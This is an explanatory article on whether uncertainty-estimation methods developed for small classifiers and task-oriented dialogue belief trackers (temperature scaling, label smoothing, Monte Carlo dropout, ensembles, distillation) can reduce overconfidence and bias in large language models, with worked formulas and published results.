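# Can uncertainty estimation from small task-oriented models address overconfidence and bias in large language models?

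## The question and the terms it needs

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning concerned with how much a model's predictions can be trusted. Researchers developed much of it on small models, each trained for one task on examples that people had labelled with the right answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from unlabelled text and answer in free prose. They often sound certain when they are wrong, and they have biases. Researchers have not settled whether the older methods can help with either problem.

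Milica Gašić raised this question in her talk *Can you trust an LLM?* at *The Lamarr Conference* (2024) in Dortmund, held by the Lamarr Institute, a German centre for artificial intelligence research. Gašić heads the Dialog Systems and Machine Learning Group at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. She said her field had moved from small expert models, which learn from labelled and homogeneous data, to large language models, which learn from largely unlabelled and heterogeneous data and can solve many tasks. Overconfidence and bias, she said, remained problems. She proposed developing methods to estimate the uncertainty of language models and making wider use of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and a reward signal strengthens those that work well.

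This was a plan for research. Gašić's wording was "we aim to develop", and she presented her reason for choosing these two lines as a belief. The Lamarr Institute's *Program* lists the session as project presentations by its fellows. Gašić made the step from small models to large ones more explicit in a companion lecture, *Why do LLMs need to worry?* There she announced methods for estimating uncertainty in task-oriented dialogue and for using it to correct wrong labels in datasets, and she offered a hypothesis about how this might help with language models. A year after Dortmund, the notice for another of her lectures, RC Trust's *What makes a good conversation* (2025), gave a somewhat different hypothesis, that the two kinds of system might work better together. The computer scientist Ute Schmid raised a related question in the title of a guest lecture, whether lessons from classifier learning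 transfer to generative AI (University of Bayreuth, 2025).

### The models

A classifier takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have already sorted. For each new email, it computes probabilities for "spam" and "not spam" that add up to one. Because the list is fixed, anyone who knows the right label can check the answer, and the probability of the chosen label directly measures the model's confidence in it.

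A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user complete a task, such as booking a hotel room. It looks things up in an external database and uses a component called a belief tracker to keep an explicit record of what the user wants. After each thing the user says, the belief tracker updates a probability for every possible value of every detail the booking needs, such as area, price and dates. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting a hotel in the north of the city and 0.2 to the centre. A belief tracker is therefore close to a set of classifiers that run at every turn. For a 2024 doctoral thesis at Düsseldorf, *Uncertainty Estimation, Management, and Utilisation in Human-Computer Dialogue*, Carel van Niekerk built a belief tracker that also supplies measures of its own uncertainty to the part of the system that chooses the next reply.

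A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Next-token training takes existing text and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. A model trained only this way is called a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between rival answers, or on rewards.

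The spam filter's 0.9 is the probability that an email is spam, whereas a language model's 0.9 is the probability of the next token. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, that such probabilities reflect how plausible a piece of text is under the training data and need not relate to the task. For example, a model asked for the capital of Rwanda can begin with "Kigali is the capital" or with "The capital of Rwanda is". The model divides its probability between the two wordings, so each looks less certain than the fact they both state.

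### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being correct. Researchers either read it from the model's output probabilities or ask the model to write it down, as in "I am 80% sure". The written kind is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence. The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that definitions vary and that some works use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, so figures from two studies may not measure the same thing.

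Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, which can only be established over many answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic et al., 2025) includes a multiple-choice question about what one gains by thinking hard while studying a new subject. The paper's model chose "fatigue" with a probability of 0.993 and gave "knowledge" 0.004. This error alone does not show that the model is overconfident, because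 a calibrated model also gets about seven in every thousand answers wrong at that level of confidence.

Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in image classifiers well before it became a concern in chatbots. They compared an early 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on the same images. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. They suggest a mechanism but do not claim to have proved it. Training rewards a network for placing more probability on the right label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising those probabilities, but the extra confidence is not justified on new examples. Overconfidence is therefore not unique to language models, and training a model on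 labelled data for a single task does not guarantee that it is calibrated.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Nobody can measure accuracy separately at each of infinitely many levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

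ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are correct, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05. Each confidence bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

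This model is overconfident in both bins, but a reader could not tell that from the ECE alone. If 65 of the second hundred had been correct, the model would have been slightly underconfident there, and the ECE would still be 0.175. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) makes this criticism of the ECE. A claim that a method reduces overconfidence requires the sign of the gap as well as its size.

A larger weakness of calibration is that it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The model in the example got 115 of 200 answers right, or 57.5%. If it attached "57.5% sure" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one,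 with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. All four models below get 115 of 200 answers right.

| Confidence on 200 answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100 answers (60 correct), 60% on 100 (55 correct) | 0.175 | 0.53 |
| The same answers with confidence lowered to 60% and 55% | 0 | 0.53 |
| 57.5% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 100 answers (90 correct), 25% on 100 (25 correct) | 0 | 0.83 |

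In the second row, lowering the confidence to match the accuracy removes all the calibration error but leaves the ranking just as poor. Only the last model would help a user, who could rely on most of the answers in one half and check the other half. ECE can therefore fall without any improvement in knowing which answers are wrong. Desi Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Calibrating Uncertainty in LLMs*, treats calibration and discrimination as separate aims that trade off against each other and against compute.

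### Uncertainty in the request and uncertainty in the model

Low confidence can have different causes, which call for different responses. Suppose a user types "Somewhere cheap in the centre, please" to a dialogue system that books restaurants and hotels. The system cannot tell which of the two the user wants. This is data (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the input or the labels. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a "perfect model" could not resolve such an ambiguity.

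Another user asks the same system for a restaurant that serves injera. The request is clear, but if the word never came up in training, the system may fail to make the connection to Ethiopian food that the receptionist might make. This is knowledge uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), which comes from what the model has not learned and can be reduced with more or better training data. More data would not clarify the first user's request, but asking whether they want a restaurant or a hotel would. Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a given input, and a system in conversation can ask for a clearer one.

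*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a language model can also produce several valid responses when it has the right answer, because the question is ambiguous or there are several good ways to phrase the reply. If ten sampled replies differ, the variation alone doesn't show its cause. The combined quantity, total uncertainty, is roughly the spread of the averaged prediction, and formulas can split it into its two parts.

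Researchers disagree about how clean the split can be. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty estimates for language-model agents, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two models of its data, each of which predicts a different outcome with complete certainty. The learner's knowledge uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if defined as the number of models remaining. Other researchers measure it by how far an input lies from familiar data, which can give a third answer. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) goes further and calls the two-way division too crude for language models, though useful as a conceptual foundation. The division is still useful in a dialogue system, where the two causes of uncertainty lead to different actions. A numerical score labelled "epistemic" needs more care, since its meaning depends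 on which definition its designers chose.

### Three meanings of bias

Gašić's abstract names bias beside overconfidence without defining it, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

Answer bias is a preference for certain labels, positions or wordings regardless of the question. For example, a model may tend to pick option A in multiple-choice tests, which shuffling the options reveals. Social bias is systematically different or stereotyped treatment of groups of people, as when a model rates the same job application lower under a different name. Statistical bias means that an estimate is too high or too low on average, and collecting more cases does not correct it.

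Overconfidence is a statistical bias, because a model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Correcting it removes that bias but may leave unfair treatment of, say, job applicants unchanged. If an employer has always favoured one group, a model that predicts which applicants the employer will invite can be very well calibrated and still reproduce that unfairness. This is because calibration compares the model's confidence with the employer's recorded decisions, which are themselves unfair.

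### The argument for transfer

No one has set out the case for carrying the methods over as a formal argument, but it needs at least the following premises.

1. The techniques work on small models. Uncertainty estimates have to make classifiers and belief trackers more reliable in the first place, or there is nothing to carry over.

2. A language model's probabilities say something about correctness. Next-token training fits them to text, true or false, and post-training then changes them again.

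3. An answer can be identified for the uncertainty to be about. A classifier's answer is its label. A page of travel advice makes dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and a joke has no correct version. Yang and colleagues call the extension of calibration methods straightforward where a language model picks a single token from a fixed set of answers, and less so where it writes freely.

4. Disagreement between models reveals missing knowledge. A common method trains several models for the same task, known together as an ensemble, and reads their disagreement as knowledge uncertainty. It fails where they have all learned the same mistake. Training several large language models is also far more expensive than training several spam filters.

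5. Confidence can be corrected without labels for every task. Finding out that answers at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time takes a set of answers that somebody has marked. With a classifier this means one set for one task. People bring requests to a language model that its developers never thought of, and a correction fitted to trivia questions may be wrong for tax advice.

6. Bias shows up as uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate can flag an answer only if confidence is low or the models disagree. If thousands of texts repeat the same stereotype, a model may well reproduce it with high confidence.

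7. The estimates improve what the system does. Something has to happen differently when confidence is low: the system asks a question, declines to answer or hands over to a person, or the user checks the answer before acting on it.

The argument about overconfidence does not depend on the premise about bias, so it could succeed even if the argument about bias failed. Gašić's group has since made a similar distinction. In 2025 experiments supported by the Lamarr fellowship programme, van Niekerk and colleagues used a language model's confidence as a reward in post-training, partly to improve its calibration. They write that the method does not correct deep-seated biases from pre-training.

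## How small classifiers estimate their uncertainty

The uncertainty estimation techniques that take the least computation adjust a single classifier's confidence to match its accuracy. Others make several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ. These take more computation but usually work better on unfamiliar inputs.

### Adjusting one network's confidence

A classifier first computes a score for each class, known as a logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before that last step:

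probability of class k = exp(logit of k ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(logit of j ÷ T), summed over all classes j

Suppose a classifier sorts hotel reviews into positive, neutral and negative, and gives one review the logits 4, 2 and 0. Temperature scaling divides all three by the same positive number, T. At T = 1, the probability of "positive" is 0.87. At T = 2, it drops to 0.67, with 0.24 for "neutral" and 0.09 for "negative". The order of the logits stays the same, so the classifier still chooses "positive" and its accuracy does not change.

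Developers choose T using labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. They look for the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability of the right label). Giving the right label a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 on this measure, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident errors push T upwards. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten steps of an optimisation program, or a fraction of a second. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after on images and text:

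| Task | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), 110-layer network | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet), 152-layer network | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Newsgroup articles in 20 categories | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news articles in 8 categories | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling helped most on images. On the newsgroup articles, it removed only about half the calibration error. A method that replaces each group of similar probabilities with the frequency observed for that group did slightly better, leaving an error of 3.6%. The Reuters classifier had almost no calibration error to begin with.

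More flexible corrections could make calibration worse. Matrix scaling recombines all the logits using a full table of weights, which for 100 categories means fitting over 10,000 numbers. Fitted on 5,000 held-out images, it raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it is much less prone to overfitting a small sample.

For a two-class classifier, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination. The ranking can change slightly when there are more classes.

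*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a model after training.

That guide, published in October 2026, also credits Guo and colleagues with finding overconfidence in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, but they tested convolutional, recurrent and averaging networks.

Label smoothing acts earlier, during training. The usual training target is 1 for the right label and 0 for every other, which rewards the ever-higher confidence that Guo and colleagues suspect behind overconfidence. Label smoothing spreads a small share of the target, ε, evenly over all K classes:

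target for the right label = 1 − ε + ε ÷ K

target for each other label = ε ÷ K

With three classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.93 for the right label and 0.03 for each of the others. A network that assigns the right label a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a worse training score than one that assigns it 0.93. This adds almost no computation to training, but developers have to decide to use it beforehand, and changing ε means retraining. It also softens the target for a glowing hotel review as much as for one that reads "fine, I suppose", although only the second is hard to label. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, confidence of 0.93 is too low.

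### Comparing several predictions

A single network can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain why in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Training fixes the network's scores near the examples it has seen. Many functions fit those examples equally well but differ further away, and the network learns only one of them. If that function rises steeply away from the examples, the softmax gives a probability close to 1.

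Their remedy uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not fit its training examples too closely. Developers normally stop doing this once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani keep the random switching on, run the same input through the network S times and average the results:

averaged prediction = (1 ÷ S) × Σ prediction in pass s, for s from 1 to S

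Monte Carlo dropout randomly samples a slightly different network for each pass, so the spread of the predictions estimates knowledge uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani show mathematically that this approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps a range of functions that fit the data and weights each by its probability.

Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it twelve images of a "1", each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. For the two images it labelled 5, the scores for 5 across 100 passes overlapped heavily with those for other digits, even though a single pass could give 5 a high probability. They suggest that the system ask a person for the label in such cases.

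Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining if the network was already trained with dropout. It requires one pass through the network per sample, but the passes can run in parallel. In an experiment on atmospheric carbon dioxide, ten passes gave a reasonable estimate.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, question the Bayesian reading. An estimate of what a model has yet to learn should depend on its training data, they argue, but developers often set the dropout rate without reference to those data. They propose training several complete networks instead. The networks have the same design and train on the same examples, but each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. With M networks, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average:

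ensemble prediction = (1 ÷ M) × Σ prediction of network m, for m from 1 to M

They recommend five networks as a default. On ImageNet, they measured what each extra network added:

| Networks in the ensemble | Wrong first choice | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

An ensemble of five networks achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that an ensemble of ten did. Ensembles improve the predictions as well as the uncertainty estimates, while temperature scaling can improve only the uncertainty estimates. However, an ensemble of M networks needs M times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as a single network.

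Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested digit classifiers on images of letters, so every possible answer was wrong. Monte Carlo dropout assigned high confidence to its answers for some letters. The ensemble's uncertainty rose as they added networks, but its networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten "1". Training networks from different starting points does not help when they all make the same mistake because of such a resemblance.

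### Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty

An ensemble makes it possible to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability:

entropy of p = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k), summed over all classes k

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. The split is then:

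total uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction

data uncertainty = average of the members' own entropies

knowledge uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

Statisticians call this last quantity mutual information. It is the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one learned which member to believe. Suppose two classifiers each estimate whether a user wants a restaurant or a hotel:

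| Probabilities for (restaurant, hotel) | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both the top and middle rows, so a system given only the average could not tell them apart. In the top row the classifiers contradict each other, whereas in the middle row they agree that the request could mean either. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to a group of doctors who give contradictory diagnoses, and the second to a group who all say they cannot make one.

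The bottom row would look the same if both classifiers had learned the same mistake.

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same examples, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated these two sources by also training ensembles on reweighted versions of the data. They report that the randomness of training accounted for most of the knowledge uncertainty in their experiments, which would explain why deep ensembles do well without varying the data. Their proof that the reweighting method converges on the Bayesian quantity assumes that some setting of the model's weights describes the data exactly, which may not be true of real classifiers.

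Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty "a modeling convention", because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the information it receives. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses with identical figures have different outcomes, and more sales records of the same kind would not settle which will sell. Adding the location would explain much of the difference, so the uncertainty that looked irreducible was partly due to missing information.

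Heiss and colleagues also object that the amount of disagreement depends on settings such as the learning rate, which developers usually choose for other reasons. An ensemble may then be too confident on unfamiliar inputs and not confident enough on familiar ones. A single temperature cannot correct both errors, since any value that lowers confidence on the unfamiliar inputs lowers it on the familiar ones too. Their method, JUCAL, fits two numbers on labelled held-out data:

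new logits of a member = (average logits + c₂ × (member's logits − average logits)) ÷ c₁

c₁ works like a temperature on each ensemble member, and c₂ widens or narrows the disagreement between members. On text classification tasks, the paper reports a negative log-likelihood up to 15% lower than with existing calibration methods. Five members calibrated this way could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. The paper describes these results as preliminary. If the results hold up, splitting uncertainty into two parts is useful in practice even though the split depends on the model, but both parts need calibrating as much as ordinary confidence does.

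### Fitting an ensemble's disagreement into one model

Running five or ten classifiers for every input may be too slow for a system that has to reply while a user waits. A Dirichlet network, also known as a prior network, offers a way round this. Instead of one probability for each class, it outputs a positive number α for each class. Together these numbers describe a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictions. It plays the part of an ensemble with infinitely many members. The average prediction is:

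probability of class k = α(k) ÷ sum of all the α values

With two classes, α values of (50, 50) and (0.1, 0.1) both average to (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in each case. At (50, 50), nearly all the imagined members give probabilities close to (0.5, 0.5), and 0.99 bits are data uncertainty. At (0.1, 0.1), most members strongly favour one class or the other, and 0.81 bits are knowledge uncertainty. The network produces both estimates in a single pass.

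Prior networks are difficult to train because a labelled example shows which class was right but not how much the members of an ensemble would have disagreed. Developers therefore also have to find examples from outside the task and train the network to be uncertain about them. Gillis and Trappenberg list a later variant, the posterior network, that doesn't need these outside examples.

Ensemble distribution distillation gets the missing information from a real ensemble. Ordinary distillation trains one small model to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction. For the two contradictory classifiers in the earlier example, that average is (0.5, 0.5), which hides their disagreement. Distribution distillation instead trains a Dirichlet network to assign high probability to each member's individual prediction. The network learns a wide distribution where the members disagreed and a narrow one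 where they agreed.

The distilled model only approximates the ensemble. For example, the Dirichlet distribution that best fits the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has both α values at about 0.65, which gives 0.38 bits of knowledge uncertainty, compared with 0.53 bits for the two ensemble members. Developers still have to train the whole ensemble once, so distillation saves computation only when the model is in use.

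### Performance on changed data

A classifier in use will receive inputs that differ from its training data, such as blurred photographs or customer questions about a new product. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the main techniques for estimating uncertainty under such changes. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths.

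Every technique became less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling did well on clean or slightly altered images, but its calibration error increased significantly with stronger distortion because the temperature T is the same for every input. A value that suits clean photographs is too low for blurred ones, which the classifier gets wrong more often.

Ensembles of ten networks gave the best results overall on the photographs, and most of the benefit came from the first five. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles did better simply because they are larger. They trained single networks with twice as many filters, the units that detect visual patterns, and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion.

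They also tested classifiers on text, which is closer to what language models do. A small network learned to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups and got 95.5% right. They then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups, for which it had no correct label. Only the ensembles were consistently more uncertain about the unfamiliar posts. Temperature scaling made little difference.

The ranking varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a range for each weight did better than ensembles, but it was hard to train on larger tasks. On data about clicks on online advertisements, Monte Carlo dropout overtook ensembles once the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categorical information. Temperature scaling did worse on the advertising data than no correction. On this evidence, an ensemble is the safest choice for a developer with enough computing power, but its confidence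 on unfamiliar inputs still needs checking.

BERT and RoBERTa fall between these small networks and today's language models. Both are transformers that learn first from unlabelled text and then from labelled examples of a particular task. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested them on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They found both models well calibrated on data like their training examples and less so on data from other sources. Temperature scaling further reduced calibration error on familiar data, while label smoothing helped on unfamiliar data. The older techniques still worked on models that had first learned from unlabelled text, but these models were still choosing from a fixed list of labels.

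### What the techniques need

The evidence supports the first premise of the argument for transfer, within limits. The techniques make small classifiers more reliable under the following conditions:

- There is a fixed list of classes. The softmax, the entropy formula and the Dirichlet distribution all divide probability among known alternatives. If the right answer is missing from the list, as with the letters shown to a digit classifier, the best outcome is high uncertainty.

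- Developers have labelled held-out data that resemble what the system will meet in use. Guo and colleagues state this as an assumption of their calibration methods. They set aside 2,259 labelled articles for the newsgroup task alone.

- Developers can see the logits or change the model. Temperature scaling needs the logits, or the full set of probabilities from which to recover them. Monte Carlo dropout has to switch units off inside the network, and label smoothing requires control of its training. A company that rents a classifier and receives only the chosen label can do none of these things.

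- The model is cheap enough to train several times. The newsgroup classifier that Ovadia and colleagues used had a single recurrent layer of 32 units, so ten copies of it were still a small system.

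## What uncertainty estimates did for task-oriented dialogue systems

Belief trackers meet most of the conditions these techniques require. They choose from fixed lists of values, learn from labelled conversations and are small enough to train ten times. Another component uses their output to decide what the system does next, so researchers can also measure whether better uncertainty estimates lead to more successful conversations.

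### Tracking what the user wants

*Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy* (Van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues, 2021) includes a conversation in which a user asks for a cheap four-star hotel. The system asks about the area, and the user replies, "I need the hotel to be eastern."

Price, star rating and area are slots, the details that the system needs for a search. Each slot has a list of possible values, including "not mentioned". After the user's reply, a belief tracker might give the area slot a probability of 0.55 for "east", 0.35 for "not mentioned" and 0.10 for everything else, and give the price slot 0.97 for "cheap". The policy, the component that chooses the next action, can then search for hotels in the east or use another turn to ask a question. In this conversation, the system asked whether the user had a specific area in mind, and the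 user answered, "The east."

Dialogue systems kept such probabilities long before they used large neural networks. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review a family of them built on partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, the system cannot observe the user's goal directly. It has only the output of a speech recogniser, which at the time got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars and public spaces. The system therefore keeps a probability for every possible state of the conversation and updates it after each turn:

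new belief in a state ∝ P(recogniser's output | state) × Σ P(state | earlier state, system's action) × old belief in the earlier state

The sum is over all earlier states, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the system starts with equal belief in "east" and "west", the user's goal does not change, and each time the user speaks, the recogniser's output favours "east" by 6 to 4. The belief in "east" rises to 0.60, then 0.69, then 0.77. A system that kept only the best guess from the latest turn would be no more confident after the third turn than after the first. Young and colleagues give this accumulation of evidence across turns as one reason why POMDP systems were more robust to speech errors.

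Exact versions were impossible to run because even a moderately sized system could have more than 10 billion states. Developers instead tracked only the most probable states or split the user's goal into separate slots. Practical systems still covered only one subject at a time, such as restaurants, and van Niekerk and colleagues note that these systems did worse than later models that learned to predict the user's goal directly from the conversation.

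Neural networks handled several subjects at once, but most of them no longer produced probabilities. The most accurate trackers copied values directly from the conversation and gave a single best answer for each slot. Researchers compared trackers on MultiWOZ, a collection of labelled conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. The usual score was joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot is right. By 2021, the best trackers reached about 60%, and they were fully confident in the states they got wrong. Neural belief trackers, which kept probabilities, reached only about 50%, so developers tended to prefer the more accurate trackers.

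### Calibrating a tracker with an ensemble

In *Knowing What You Know*, van Niekerk, Heck and colleagues (2020) tried to make a neural belief tracker's probabilities trustworthy. They started with SUMBT, a tracker built on the language model BERT, and applied most of the techniques researchers use for this purpose on classifiers. For their main ensemble, they trained ten trackers with label smoothing, each on a different random sample of 7,500 conversations.

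The paper uses the confidence of the least certain slot as the confidence for the whole turn. If the tracker assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.55 to its chosen values for price, stars and area, its confidence for the turn is 0.55. The paper gives no unit for the resulting calibration error, so its figures are best compared with each other.

| Technique | Every slot right | Right value among the top three | Calibration error |
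|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.8% | 70.0% | 2.00 |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 46.8% | 70.0% | 4.76 |
| Ordinary training with Monte Carlo dropout, 35 passes | 47.2% | 71.1% | 2.91 |
| Label smoothing | 46.3% | 74.6% | 1.29 |
| Ensemble of ten with label smoothing | 48.4% | 84.1% | 0.84 |

Temperature scaling, the technique that requires the least computation for image classifiers, more than doubled the calibration error. Van Niekerk and colleagues attribute this to the method applying the same correction to every prediction. Monte Carlo dropout also increased the error in their table, although they interpret their plot of accuracy against confidence as showing an improvement. Label smoothing improved calibration on its own, and the full ensemble improved it most.

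The ensemble also had the right value among its top three candidates far more often, although its first choices were only slightly more accurate. This score counts the top three only for slots with at least five candidates. When the tracker is wrong, it usually still gives the right value some probability, and a well-chosen question could make that value the top candidate. Van Niekerk and colleagues expected this to make conversations more successful, but they did not test this by connecting the tracker to a policy.

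### Giving the policy the uncertainty estimates

The 2021 study did connect them. Van Niekerk and colleagues first built SetSUMBT, a more accurate tracker that represents each slot and value with a sequence of vectors instead of the single vector used in SUMBT. They again trained ten copies on different samples of the data.

An ensemble of ten trackers took 768 milliseconds to process a turn on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 78 for a single tracker. Van Niekerk and colleagues considered the ensemble too slow for real-time use on a private device, so they distilled it into a single tracker, in two versions. The first learned the ensemble's average prediction and provided confidence and total uncertainty. The second learned a Dirichlet distribution and also provided knowledge uncertainty.

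| Tracker | Every slot right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One SetSUMBT | 51.11% | 15.13% |
| Ensemble of ten | 52.04% | 6.84% |
| Distilled from the average | 52.26% | 7.54% |
| Distilled from the distribution | 51.22% | 7.09% |

The ensemble more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE), and both distilled trackers kept over nine-tenths of that improvement while needing only the compute of a single model. Accuracy hardly changed. However, the SetSUMBT ensemble's probabilities were farther from the right answers than those of SUMBT, an older and less accurate tracker (a distance of about 1.19, compared with 1.11).

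For each slot, the policy received the most probable value and its confidence. This kept the input small but discarded the second and third candidates, which the 2020 ensemble had been good at preserving. Total uncertainty restores part of this information. If "east" and "west" each have a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If "east" has a probability of 0.5 and ten other values share the rest equally, it is 2.7 bits. The confidence is 0.5 in both cases, but asking "East or west?" would make sense only in the first.

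For comparison, van Niekerk and colleagues trained policies without uncertainty by rounding every confidence to 0 or 1. All the policies learned first from recorded conversations and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated user. To make the simulated user harder to understand, they varied the wording of 20% of its actions, so that it might say "It will be just me" when booking for one person.

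They then recruited 380 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each assignment, a person talked to two systems in random order, pursuing the same goal with both, such as finding the name and phone number of a guest house in the city centre. The two systems had the same tracker, but only one used uncertainty. The person then judged whether each conversation had succeeded and rated the system from 1 to 5. There were about 550 conversations for each of six systems.

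| Tracker | Uncertainty given to the policy | Success, simulated user | Success, people | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SetSUMBT | None | 78.7% | 49.0% | 2.68 |
| One SetSUMBT | Confidence | 83.3% | 67.1% | 3.47 |
| Distilled from the average | None | 82.3% | 64.1% | 3.29 |
| Distilled from the average | Confidence and total uncertainty | 86.8% | 68.3% | 3.36 |
| Distilled from the distribution | None | 83.8% | 66.3% | 3.35 |
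| Distilled from the distribution | Confidence and knowledge uncertainty | 85.2% | 71.6% | 3.52 |

Every system did better with uncertainty estimates than without them, both in simulation and with people. The two systems in each pair share a tracker and therefore have the same joint goal accuracy, so they would have tied on a benchmark that scored only the tracker. The improvement did not depend on longer conversations, since the best system averaged 6.31 turns and its counterpart without uncertainty estimates averaged 6.25.

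The size of the improvement is much less certain. The rise from 49.0% to 67.1% is the most striking result, but the baseline is unusually low. Without uncertainty, the single SetSUMBT tracker succeeded 17 percentage points less often with people than the tracker distilled from the distribution, although their joint goal accuracy differs by only 0.1 points. The two systems were 5 points apart in simulation.

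One possible cause is the choice of policy. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained five policies for each setting from different random starting points, but tested only the one closest to the average in simulation on people. A policy that is typical with a simulated user may be unusually poor with real ones. Rounding may also have preserved some of the benefit of better calibration, because a confidence of 0.6 becomes 1 while a better calibrated 0.4 becomes 0. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, and testing all five policies on people would have helped.

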